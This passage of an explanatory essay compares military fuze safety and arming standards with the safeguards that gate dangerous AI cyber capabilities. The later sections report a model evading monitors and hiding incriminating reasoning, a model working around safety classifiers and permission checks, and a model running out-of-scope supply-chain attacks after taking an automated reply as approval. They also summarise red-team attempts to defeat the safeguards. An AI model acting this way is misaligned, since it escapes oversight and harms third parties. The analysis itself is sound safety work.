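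The joint council has since lost much of its role too. In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders ordered an end to the joint system for setting weapon requirements (*Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In a memorandum dated 7 November, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Office of the Secretary of War told the council to stop, as far as the law allows, validating the services' requirements. It also told the services to remove reviews and certifications of little value and to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost.

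The memorandum does not mention insensitive munitions, and the 2001 law places the duty on the secretary, not the council. The most likely effect is that each service will approve more of its own exceptions. A service that urgently needs ammunition would then decide whether it is safe enough, with less outside scrutiny.

Pressure to produce more shells is also growing. The House Armed Services Committee's *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom*, a fact sheet on the defense bill for fiscal 2027, describes a provision that would require the Army to expand its plants until they can make 100,000 155mm shells a month. A manufacturer trying to meet that target has a reason to avoid changing the explosive.

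The Forrestal fire supports both sides of this dispute. The old bombs were aboard because there were not enough new ones, so a safety rule that slows production could leave crews handling older, less safe munitions. But extra production would have helped on the Forrestal only because the newer bombs were also safer. Producing sensitive munitions faster would expose more ships and depots to the hazard.

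### Making an AI model less hazardous

A developer can make a model less hazardous by filtering text that teaches a dangerous subject out of its training data. It can also try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Both methods change the model itself, so they may still help if someone copies the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and runs it without the developer's other safeguards. This matters especially when the developer publishes the weights.

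Filtering training data is closer to eliminating a hazard, the first choice in MIL-STD-882's design order of precedence, than to making a munition insensitive, because no user can get the removed knowledge from the model. It is therefore most attractive when the dangerous knowledge is specialized and few legitimate users need it.

O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related text, the models showed substantial resistance to learning it for up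 to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). That was more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after training.

Unlearning has a weaker record. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger gave models access to some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed and tested whether they recovered others. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy. Most of the information had evidently stayed in the weights unused, much as an explosive in a fireproof box is still explosive and is safe only while the box stays closed.

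Filters also miss a few dangerous documents, and a large model might learn a good deal from them. Shilov and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), therefore confined a subject to a designated part of the model during training and deleted that part afterwards. They tested this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some documents were mislabeled, their method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than ordinary filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as after a common unlearning method.

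Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This hurt the models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, but did less damage to knowledge the researchers wanted to keep. The effect grew with model size, and for the largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

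These results are encouraging, but they come from models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The trend Rathi and Radford found suggests that filtering could work better at larger scale, though a more capable model may work out the missing facts from the general science it has kept. The Forrestal firefighters trusted a ten-minute figure that was correct for a different bomb, and a developer could make the same mistake by applying the 10,000-step result to a much larger model without repeating the test.

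Whether a model stays useful after dangerous knowledge is removed depends on the subject. Removing specialized knowledge of biological threats would inconvenience some vaccine researchers and few other people, though tests of unrelated abilities would not detect this harm. Filtering is much less suited to software, because a model without knowledge of how programs fail would probably program poorly.

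A filtered model can also regain the removed knowledge without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their input, for example by a search tool. This is a serious limitation because many current models can search the web and read long documents. Filtering should still help where the information is hard to find, or where using it takes skill that a model cannot pick up from a few pages. Where the information is easy to find, a developer also has to control what the model may retrieve and whom it may help.

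## How fuzes keep a weapon from arming too early

On the Forrestal, a safety mechanism kept the stray rocket's warhead from exploding. A less sensitive explosive is not enough on its own, because every munition needs a way to set off its main charge on purpose. If that happened too early, even an insensitive munition would explode among the people handling it.

*MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994), a Pentagon guide to fuzes, lists three functions of a fuze: keeping the munition safe during storage, handling and launch; arming it once the fuze senses the conditions of actual use; and firing it at the right point in space or time. A safety and arming device performs the first two. In a typical mechanical design, a barrier separates the part that starts the explosion from the main charge, and locks hold the barrier in place. Each lock, together with whatever senses the condition for opening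 it, is a safety feature. Once the barrier has moved, the fuze is armed, meaning that a firing signal will set off the weapon.

The Pentagon's safety criteria for fuzes are in MIL-STD-1316. According to Redington's Army presentation *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent conditions before a weapon could arm. The Navy put its rules into a standard in June 1967. A 1970 revision, listed in a government catalog as the Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1971), replaced both that standard and a separate Army one. The U.S. military revalidated the latest revision, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), in February 2023. The 1998 revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*, excludes hand grenades, mines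 and other items that people put in place by hand, and nuclear weapons, which have their own protective devices.

### One shell from the factory to safe separation

An artillery shell's fuze can have two locks. The violent acceleration of firing opens one, and the spin the gun gives the shell opens the other.

Nobody in the factory should be able to assemble the device in the armed position or leave out a part that keeps it safe. In *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices*, a guide for the US Navy, Sauerlaender (2001) prefers designs that cannot be assembled incorrectly. The fallback is to inspect every finished unit, using different people and tools from those used in assembly, but he advises against relying on this because it costs more and leaves more room for error.

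The shell then spends years in depots and on trucks, where heat, damp, vibration or a fall must not open the locks. This period usually accounts for most of the risk. In one of Sauerlaender's worked examples, a very reliable missile part spends 20 years in storage and two minutes in launch and flight. Storage contributes 53 percent of its total probability of failure and the two minutes contribute 0.05 percent, even though the part fails thousands of times more often per hour in flight. An analyst who counted only launch and flight would overestimate the safety of a device by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

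When the crew fires the gun, the fuze's locks begin to open as intended. The shell must not explode in the barrel, where it could kill the crew, and it should not finish arming there. After leaving the barrel, it has to stay unarmed until it reaches safe separation, the distance at which an explosion would no longer pose an unacceptable danger to the crew. According to Janow's *An Overview of the U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, the board defines this as the distance at which the crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has a 50% chance of breaking bare skin.

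The failure limits in MIL-STD-1316 apply only until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection from the munition. If a shell arms on time and then hits the wrong village, its safety and arming device has still met the standard.

### The criteria and the reasons for them

A fuze that arms by accident has failed, even if nothing explodes, because any stray firing signal can set off the weapon once the barrier is out of the way. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a summary of three decades of Navy practice, describes treating accidental arming as a failure as part of a deliberately conservative approach. Partial arming can count too, because under *MIL-STD-1316E* a fuze with a barrier is armed once the barrier would let the explosion through in 0.5 percent of cases, measured at 95 percent confidence.

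A fuze needs at least two independent safety features, each able on its own to prevent accidental arming. *MIL-STD-1316E* calls a safety feature independent if the function or malfunction of other features does not affect its integrity. A lock that only holds another lock shut does not count as a second feature, because the fuze could still arm if the lock underneath failed.

The two features must also respond to different environments, which in this standard are specific physical conditions such as acceleration, spin or air pressure. Janow, who chaired the Army's board, warns that velocity and acceleration do not count as different, since a weapon that accelerates gains velocity. Firing an artillery shell causes both spin and acceleration, but these do count as different, probably because few accidents would produce them together. A shell that falls off a truck gets a hard jolt but does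 not spin as it would in a gun barrel.

At least one safety feature must depend on something that happens after the weapon starts to move during launch, or after it has left. Otherwise, a series of mistakes on the ground could arm a weapon still in its rack. The standard says an action that starts a launch can count as an environment only if its signal irreversibly commits the munition to launching.

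But fuze engineers generally distrust commands and other events inside the weapon. A guidance computer might send the same message when it malfunctions as when it works properly. Fowler gives the example of a battery that sometimes activates by accident. If the fuze treated the battery's power as evidence of a launch, it would mistake an accidental activation for a launch. Physical conditions outside the weapon are better evidence because faults inside it cannot easily produce them. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), an Army presentation for fuze designers, describes a proposal in which a missile's guidance computer confirms to the fuze that the missile has accelerated for long enough after the launch signal. The quiz asks why this proposal is invalid, and one of the possible answers is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself.

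This rule is hard to follow for some weapons. A missile's acceleration is unlike anything else it undergoes, but a bomb only falls, so bomb fuzes tend to be more complex than missile fuzes, according to Fowler. When a second environment is very hard to sense, Janow's board may accept an event instead if the fuze's logic also checks it, for example by requiring it to occur within a set period.

Arming must also wait until the weapon reaches safe separation, under all the conditions in which troops will use it. However, some commanders need to attack targets closer than that distance. Fowler acknowledges that designers sometimes have to compromise, because an enemy who survives can shoot back and may be more dangerous than one's own warhead.

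Finally, engineers try to use safety features only for safety. If a sensor served both the guidance system and the fuze, someone might later change it to improve guidance without considering the fuze. Combining functions also makes it harder to justify the cost of testing everything to the fuze's standard. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), which outlined the revision then in preparation, described a requirement to isolate the control and operation of safety features from other processes in the munition. If a designer cannot isolate them, the shared parts, including any software, must also meet the fuze standard.

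### How often a fuze may fail

*MIL-STD-1316E* sets separate limits for arming too early and for functioning too early. A fuze functions when it produces an output that can set off the munition. Redington gives the same limits in 2024:

| Period | Limit for arming too early | Limit for functioning too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
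| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

"Before launch" means before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence. The middle row applies only to munitions fired from a tube.

The arming limit becomes looser because the fuze has to open its locks at some point. Once firing has opened the shell's first lock, one more failure may be enough to arm it. The standard doesn't allow a single failure to arm the fuze before the arming sequence begins. During the sequence, designers must keep the times when a single failure could arm the fuze as few and as brief as possible, and as close as possible to the end of the intended delay. The time at risk is also much shorter than the years in storage.

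The limit for functioning stays at one in a million until the shell leaves the gun tube, since an explosion inside it would be disastrous for the crew. After that, the standard gives no number, but the rate must still be consistent with the risk of premature explosion that the program has accepted.

The limit before launch matches the boundary of the Improbable level in MIL-STD-882E. It applies to each fuze, not to a whole stockpile.

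### Working a fault tree

Engineers estimate these rates with a fault tree. They start from the event they want to prevent, such as premature arming, and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two failures must both happen, the engineers join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, they use an OR gate, add the two probabilities and subtract their product.

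Redington illustrates the OR gate with coins. The chance of getting at least one head from two coins is 50 percent plus 50 percent minus 25 percent, or 75 percent. Analysts often leave out the subtraction, which barely changes the result when failures are rare. But with three coins, this shortcut would give a 150 percent chance of at least one head. He warns that a result above 100 percent shows a lack of understanding, and that an analyst who relies on probabilities below one in a trillion has also missed the point.

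For the artillery shell, suppose that each lock fails to hold in 1 of every 1,000 fuzes at some time before launch. Both must fail for the fuze to arm, so the analyst uses an AND gate:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The fuze just meets the limit, but multiplying the two locks' failure rates is valid only if the locks fail independently. Fowler points out that complete independence is impossible, because two mechanical locks may, for example, depend on the same housing. Suppose 1 percent of each lock's failures come from a crack in the housing that releases both locks at once. The crack would then release both locks in 1 percent of 1 in 1,000 fuzes, which is 1 in 100,000. Both locks would also fail separately in about 1 in a million fuzes. In total, about 1.1 in 100,000 fuzes would fail, which is 11 times the limit.

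Making each lock ten times more reliable would still leave the fuze slightly over the limit. If each lock failed in 1 of 10,000 fuzes and 1 percent of those failures were still shared, the total would be about 1.01 in a million. Adding a third lock to the original two in the same housing would help even less. The crack would release that one too, so the total would remain at about 1 in 100,000. A designer would do better to find and remove the shared cause, or to choose locks that the same cause cannot affect.

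Revision F treats this problem more explicitly than its predecessor, which used "common mode" for several kinds of linked failure. Janow's 2012 outline defines a common-cause failure as one in which a single cause, such as heat, makes two or more components fail, even if they fail in different ways. In a common-mode failure, components fail in the same way, even if the causes differ. The cracked housing is a common cause. Sauerlaender recommends building the features with different technologies and physically separating their control logic to avoid failures that defeat several protections at once.

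Engineers can also work backward through the tree to find how reliable each part must be. In Sauerlaender's example, an electronic device arms only if three independent switches all fail. He multiplies each estimated failure rate by five to allow for poor data and variation between parts. Each switch may then fail at most 2 times in 1,000, because five times that rate is 1 in 100, and the probability of three such failures together is one in a million. If each switch has ten parts and the failure of any one would make the switch fail, each part may fail about 2 times in 10,000.

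Sauerlaender tells analysts to assume an error in at least 1 of every 100 human actions, and calls even that very optimistic. Under stress, the rate can rise to several in ten. A step that depends on one person acting correctly is therefore a weak substitute for a lock that fails one time in a thousand, which supports MIL-STD-882E's decision to rank procedures last.

### Why the analysis assumes that software will fail

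In *The DoD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group's (FESWG) Technical Manual* (2007), Hughes explains that the growing use of electronic logic devices in fuze safety features had created a need for more detailed requirements. In *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (2011), Hughes cautions that some devices may suit this work better than others, but designers can implement any of them unsafely.

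Redington reports that, under the Army board's guidance, analysts assign software and processor logic failure probabilities of around 100 percent in the fault tree. They assume this worst case to check whether the hardware is enough to keep the fuze within its limit.

Suppose a program is meant to send a firing signal when the shell reaches its target. The analyst assumes that it will certainly send the signal too early. The signal can set off the shell only if the mechanical barrier has also moved out of place, so the fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate. If the barrier fails before launch in at most 1 of 1,000,000 fuzes, the probability of both failures is at most 1 × 1/1,000,000, and the fuze meets its limit whatever the program does. The analyst therefore doesn't need to trace the ways the program could go wrong, a shortcut Redington calls pruning the tree.

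With this assumption, the analyst also does not have to estimate how likely the software is to fail. Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a metal part breaks. But a programming error is present in every copy of the software and takes effect whenever the right inputs occur, so years of correct operation with other inputs are weak evidence that the software will not fail. For much the same reason, MIL-STD-882E does not rely on probability for software.

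But pruning works only if the software cannot also move the barrier. If the same program could both open the locks and send the firing signal, the analyst would have to assume that it did both, and the result would be 1 × 1, or 1. Janow's guidelines therefore call for limiting safety-critical software. The guidance computer may pass on raw sensor data, but the fuze's logic should interpret them. If the guidance computer processes the data first, it becomes safety-critical too. Fowler estimates that it would then need a safety failure rate of no more than one in a million, which is usually too expensive to achieve.

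MIL-STD-1316E allows software to control safety features. Where software directly controls or removes one, the standard requires detailed analysis and testing to ensure that no design weakness or credible failure can compromise the feature. Janow's 2012 outline adds that electronic designs without a physical barrier need at least two separate logic devices, so that one faulty device cannot arm the weapon alone. AI access controls are mostly software and rarely have anything like a mechanical barrier behind them.

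### Safety against reliability

Fowler says that a safety and arming device may fail to stay safe at most once in a million times, and that it may have to work as intended with a reliability of up to 0.995, shown at 90 percent confidence. Fowler describes these two demands as sometimes conflicting. A fuze that never armed, for example, would meet the first but not the second. At a required reliability of 0.995, a fuze is allowed to fail to work 5,000 times as often as it is allowed to fail to stay safe.

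Safety conflicts with reliability because every lock that can prevent an accident can also stick. Suppose each lock opens correctly in 99.8 percent of launches. A fuze with two locks would then arm in about 99.6 percent of launches and meet the reliability target. Adding a third lock would make the fuze safer in storage, but it would arm in only about 99.4 percent of launches and miss the target. A missile that fails to explode also wastes money. In 1999, a guided missile cost between $50,000 and $1.5 million, and its safety and arming device cost between $500 and $15,000.

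Engineers want a fuze to remain safe when a part breaks, even if the weapon then fails to explode. Fowler calls a fuze a dud only if it receives all the correct conditions and does not set off the warhead. A fuze that senses the wrong conditions and does not arm has worked as designed, although the munition still lands unexploded. This distinction helps engineers diagnose failures, but a design that protects the crew by failing safe can still leave unexploded ordnance for a farmer to find in a field. The Army considers unexploded ordnance in a separate review of overall safety.

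The Army has relaxed its preferences for weapons it particularly wants. Janow describes command-arm rounds, whose fuzes finish arming close to the point where they explode. Troops can use these rounds against an enemy behind a wall, sometimes at a range shorter than safe separation, and may fire them over friendly soldiers. Late arming protects the soldiers underneath, but one design relied on stored energy to finish arming, and part of its protection was a block that did not fully qualify as a lock. The board approved the design after rigorous tests, including some with the other lock missing, and after concluding that any credible accident would still require at least two failures. Janow still asked the fuze industry whether there was a better way.

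### How much confidence one in a million deserves

No program can test enough fuzes to show directly that they meet the limit. Sauerlaender's table of sample sizes lists about 3.8 million test items to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million at 95 percent confidence, with no more than one failure. That figure appears to be slightly off, because the usual formula gives about 3 million items if none fails and 4.7 million if one does, but either number would cost far too much to test.

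This is another reason for requiring two features. Showing that one lock fails no more than once in 1,000 times takes a few thousand tests, which is at least conceivable. The program can then multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both locks would fail. That calculation is valid only if the locks fail independently, which engineers have to establish by examining the design, because testing each lock separately does not show it.

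Experience in service does not fill the gap either. Fowler reports that the Navy had put more than 175,000 of its Mark series devices into service since 1957 without one safety failure. He credits this excellent record largely to the use of launch acceleration as an arming condition. But the record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 58,000. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit, there would still be roughly a one-in-six chance of no failures in that many devices.

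Much of the argument therefore depends on the fault tree, whose result depends on the probabilities analysts put into it. Sauerlaender says that when a design comes out close to the limit, companies sometimes adjust the calculation to avoid a redesign, for example by choosing more favorable data. He adds that experts usually notice and then place little trust in the analysis. He recommends a quick calculation with pessimistic figures at the start, before anyone has spent much money on the design.

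Even an honest analysis can include only the failures that somebody has thought of, and the two described here would not be obvious entries in a fault tree. Fowler describes a technician who accidentally hardened a latch during manufacture and did not report it. Tiny cracks formed, and the latch later broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had passed every test in the military's fuze standard. Redington, drawing on 40 years of experience, recalls certified components that failed because someone had marked them "pass".

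MIL-STD-1316E requires programs to verify the failure rates only "to the extent practical". Redington says the main purpose of the fault tree is to show that the design has no single point of failure. That claim is easier to check than a rate of one in a million, because a reviewer can consider what would happen if each part broke, one at a time. The reviewer may still overlook something, but does not need data from millions of fuzes to find a lock that has no backup.

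## Restricting dangerous AI capabilities, compared with fuze arming

Capability gating restricts a dangerous AI capability to certain users or conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model skilled enough at attacking computer systems to need such gates. Both companies described their gates in enough detail to compare them with a fuze's locks.

### Two releases in September 2026

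On 1 September Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. With those safeguards off, the model built a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials against part of an older version of Firefox. The test left out some of the browser's usual defenses, but it gives some idea of the capability that the safeguards restrict.

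Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI declined to name the companies.

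Other defenders are supposed to get access later through Daybreak, OpenAI's program for supplying security models to companies and governments. OpenAI announced in August that it would split Daybreak into two tiers, ITPro reported. Astra's advanced capabilities are due to reach more users through one of those tiers, Daybreak Blue.

### How one request passes through the gates

A hospital's IT department might ask Fable 5.1 to search the software in its infusion pumps for flaws. The department would have only the compiled program, which is the form a computer runs, and not the source code the manufacturer's programmers wrote.

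Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so the model is one safeguard. This request looks innocent, and the model would probably help. But Anthropic also runs a probe that checks the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) across all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. Flagged traffic goes to a classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained on harmful exchanges. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

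Anthropic would probably block the hospital's request. It lets every user search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic used the same fallback for the previous version in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

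The hospital could then apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for vetted organizations. At launch the program offered Claude Opus 5 rather than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic planned to add soon. tbreak reported that access to Mythos 5.1 was at first limited to a set of US organizations. Enterprise customers can also buy Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review.

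OpenAI's gates follow a similar pattern. Astra refuses harmful requests, classifiers check the traffic, and investigators look for abuse afterwards. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI also runs classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized. This monitoring mainly protects against the model itself doing something nobody asked for.

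### Independence and what each layer senses

A fuze needs at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions. The AI layers differ in what they examine and in how far they depend on the model they guard:

| Layer | What it examines | Is it separate from the guarded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation | No |
| Activation probe | The model's internal response to the conversation | Partly |
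| Classifier | The conversation | Yes |
| Identity check | The customer | Yes |
| Monitoring of agents | The model's written reasoning and its actions | Partly |

A fuze's two locks must both fail before it arms by accident. The two stages Anthropic describes, a probe and a classifier, work differently. The classifier checks only requests the probe has flagged, so a harmful request gets through if either one misses it. On a fault tree, this is an OR gate. If each missed 1 in 100 of the harmful requests it checked, together they would miss almost 2 in 100.

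This arrangement lets Anthropic set the probe to flag far too much, because the classifier will clear most of the innocent traffic. The classifier protects legitimate users from the probe's false alarms, and safety depends on the probe missing very little harmful traffic.

The model's own refusal is closer to a second lock. A user gets harmful help only if the probe or the classifier misses the request and the model also complies. But all these layers use the same conversation, so wording that gets a harmful request past the classifier may well get it past the model for the same reason. The fuze board's warning that velocity and acceleration are not different conditions applies fairly well here. The probe is a partial exception because activations might reveal something the wording hides, but the model still computes them from the same words.

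An identity check tests a different condition from a content check, so a request that passed both would have met two separate conditions, somewhat like the acceleration and spin that arm an artillery shell's fuze. In practice, Anthropic mostly uses one check in place of the other. Fable users face strict content checks without special vetting, whereas Mythos users are vetted and then face looser content checks in the fields they were vetted for. OpenAI comes closer to combining the two when it applies stricter content rules to suspicious accounts, although an attacker with a clean account would avoid those stricter rules.

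### Signals of legitimate use

Launch acceleration is good evidence that a weapon has been launched because almost nothing else produces it, but anyone can falsely tell a model that they are testing their own network. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

The rule about compiled programs is an attempt at a better signal. Companies usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so access to it is some evidence that a user is a defender. For open-source software this evidence is weak, because anyone can download the code. The signal also misses legitimate users like the hospital, which has a good reason to test its pumps but doesn't have their source code.

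Vetting is much harder to fake than a claim made in conversation. But it establishes only who the customer is and can't show what they will do later, and anyone who steals the customer's login gets the same access. Vetting also happens before use, whereas at least one of a fuze's safety features must depend on the launch itself. A credential obtained once and used for months is more like a lock that a technician opens in the depot. To meet the fuze rule, a developer would need a further check each time someone uses the capability, such as proof that the customer controls the system under test.

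### Separation and the safe state

Anthropic's outer safeguards follow fairly well the fuze engineers' rule that safety features should be separate from the rest of the weapon. Nachez notes in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes them as a configuration applied when the model runs, distinct from the weights. The company can therefore adjust them without retraining the model. But anyone who runs the weights without that configuration gets the full capability, so the weights also need protection.

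Monitoring an agent's reasoning fits the comparison with fuze arming less well. The monitor relies partly on what the model writes while it works, and a fuze engineer would not accept a report from the guidance computer as proof that the missile had launched. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade monitoring. The monitors also check actions, which are harder to disguise.

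Unlike a warhead, an AI model can also interfere with its own safeguards, a problem fuze designers have never had to plan for. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs.

A fuze that senses the wrong conditions stays unarmed. When a Fable request is blocked, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which is a similar safe state. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. That is true only while the classifiers keep catching such tasks, and it is reassuring only if Opus 4.8 is safe to offer. OpenAI's agent monitor pauses a task and may ask the user to review the next action. If the customer's own software is calling the model, the monitor stops the task altogether. Asking the user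 is reasonable when the model is misbehaving but wouldn't help against a malicious user.

These safe states apply when a layer detects something, but a layer can also break down or miss a harmful request. If a classifier goes offline, the developer can make the service refuse requests until the classifier is running again, which is how a fail-safe fuze would behave. A miss is worse because the request looks like ordinary traffic, so the most capable model answers it and no part of the system moves to a safe state.

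### What repeated attempts do to the odds

In a hypothetical system, two layers each miss 1 in 100 harmful requests, and harm results only if both miss. If they fail independently, both miss 1 in 10,000. If they miss the same requests, the rate stays at 1 in 100. Even a modest overlap matters, as with the cracked fuze housing. If the layers share a tenth of their misses, about 1.1 in 1,000 harmful requests get past both.

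An attacker can also try again. At 1 in 10,000 per try, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent tries is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

Nobody drops the same shell 10,000 times in the hope that it will arm, so fuze engineers can mostly ignore this problem.

Because attackers can try repeatedly, detection after the fact is valuable to an AI developer even when the other layers are good. If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the developer closes an account after 50 suspicious tries, the attacker has about a 0.5 percent chance per account and would need roughly 200 accounts for a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Identity checks make each new account harder to get. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Repeating a failed request may be pointless, while someone who learns from each failure can have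 a much better chance than calculated.

Developers now include repeated attacks in their tests. In one series of tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns. The attackers had a limited number of attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls per session and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

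### What tests of safeguards have found

Many published figures cover only the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber requests written to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI's tests of this kind use deliberately difficult prompts, many designed to defeat earlier models, and leave out the classifiers that run in production. So Astra's 8.5 percent miss rate, which would be terrible for a fuze, is not its rate in ordinary use.

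Anthropic tested its model, also without the production classifiers, on single requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas, including illegal drugs and cyberattacks. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests when developers called it directly, and to 99.53 percent on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds standing instructions. The rate of harmful responses therefore fell from about 5.3 percent to 0.5 percent, while wrongful refusals of sensitive but legitimate requests rose from 0 to 0.34 percent. That increase is small compared with the reduction in harmful responses, and the 0.34 percent rate is similar to the 0.5 percent of launches in which a missile's safety and arming device may fail to work.

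The classifiers also block some requests they should allow. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but still more than Claude Opus 5 does, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

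Even a low error rate can affect many legitimate users, because attackers are rare. If 1 in 10,000 requests were malicious and a safeguard wrongly refused 0.34 percent of the rest, it would refuse about 34 legitimate requests for every malicious one it received. The rate across all traffic is probably lower, since Anthropic measured 0.34 percent on sensitive topics only. But the people who ask about sensitive topics include the defenders whom the developers most want to help.

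Tests of the whole set of safeguards are closer to what an attacker would face. Anthropic's classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in its own cyber test set, and the company hired outside testers to look for ways past them:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no general method of defeating the safeguards and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end in a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided.
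- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use, meaning that both attackers and defenders might ask them. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions.

These results are good, but they cannot show that the safeguards come close to the fuze standard. Even if all of 10a Labs' prompts had been independent trials, 6,700 failures would show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate was below about 1 in 2,200. Anthropic describes defeating the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

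People have defeated the safeguards of other leading models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that works against what it called the best-defended systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which US government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an outsider take over someone else's agent. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but on further analysis they got past those protections too, with a success rate of about 50 percent.

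### Astra without its classifiers

On 28 September 2026 AISI published the results of a test that shows how much Astra depends on its outer safeguards. Before the model's release, the institute ran it in a simulated security exercise with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the environment had no internet access and that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task.

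Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for this, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

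The result does not mean that the public version of Astra attacks outsiders in 29 percent of its tasks. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off filters that ordinary users cannot, to see what a model does without them. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. The model may also have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation, and AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of the test.

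But the finding weakens the case for counting the model's own restraint as a strong, independent lock. OpenAI had run a different test, also without production safeguards, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none, but in AISI's test Sol behaved better than Astra. Good behavior in one situation is evidently weak evidence of good behavior in another. OpenAI had already added a caution to Astra's system card on 9 September that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings.

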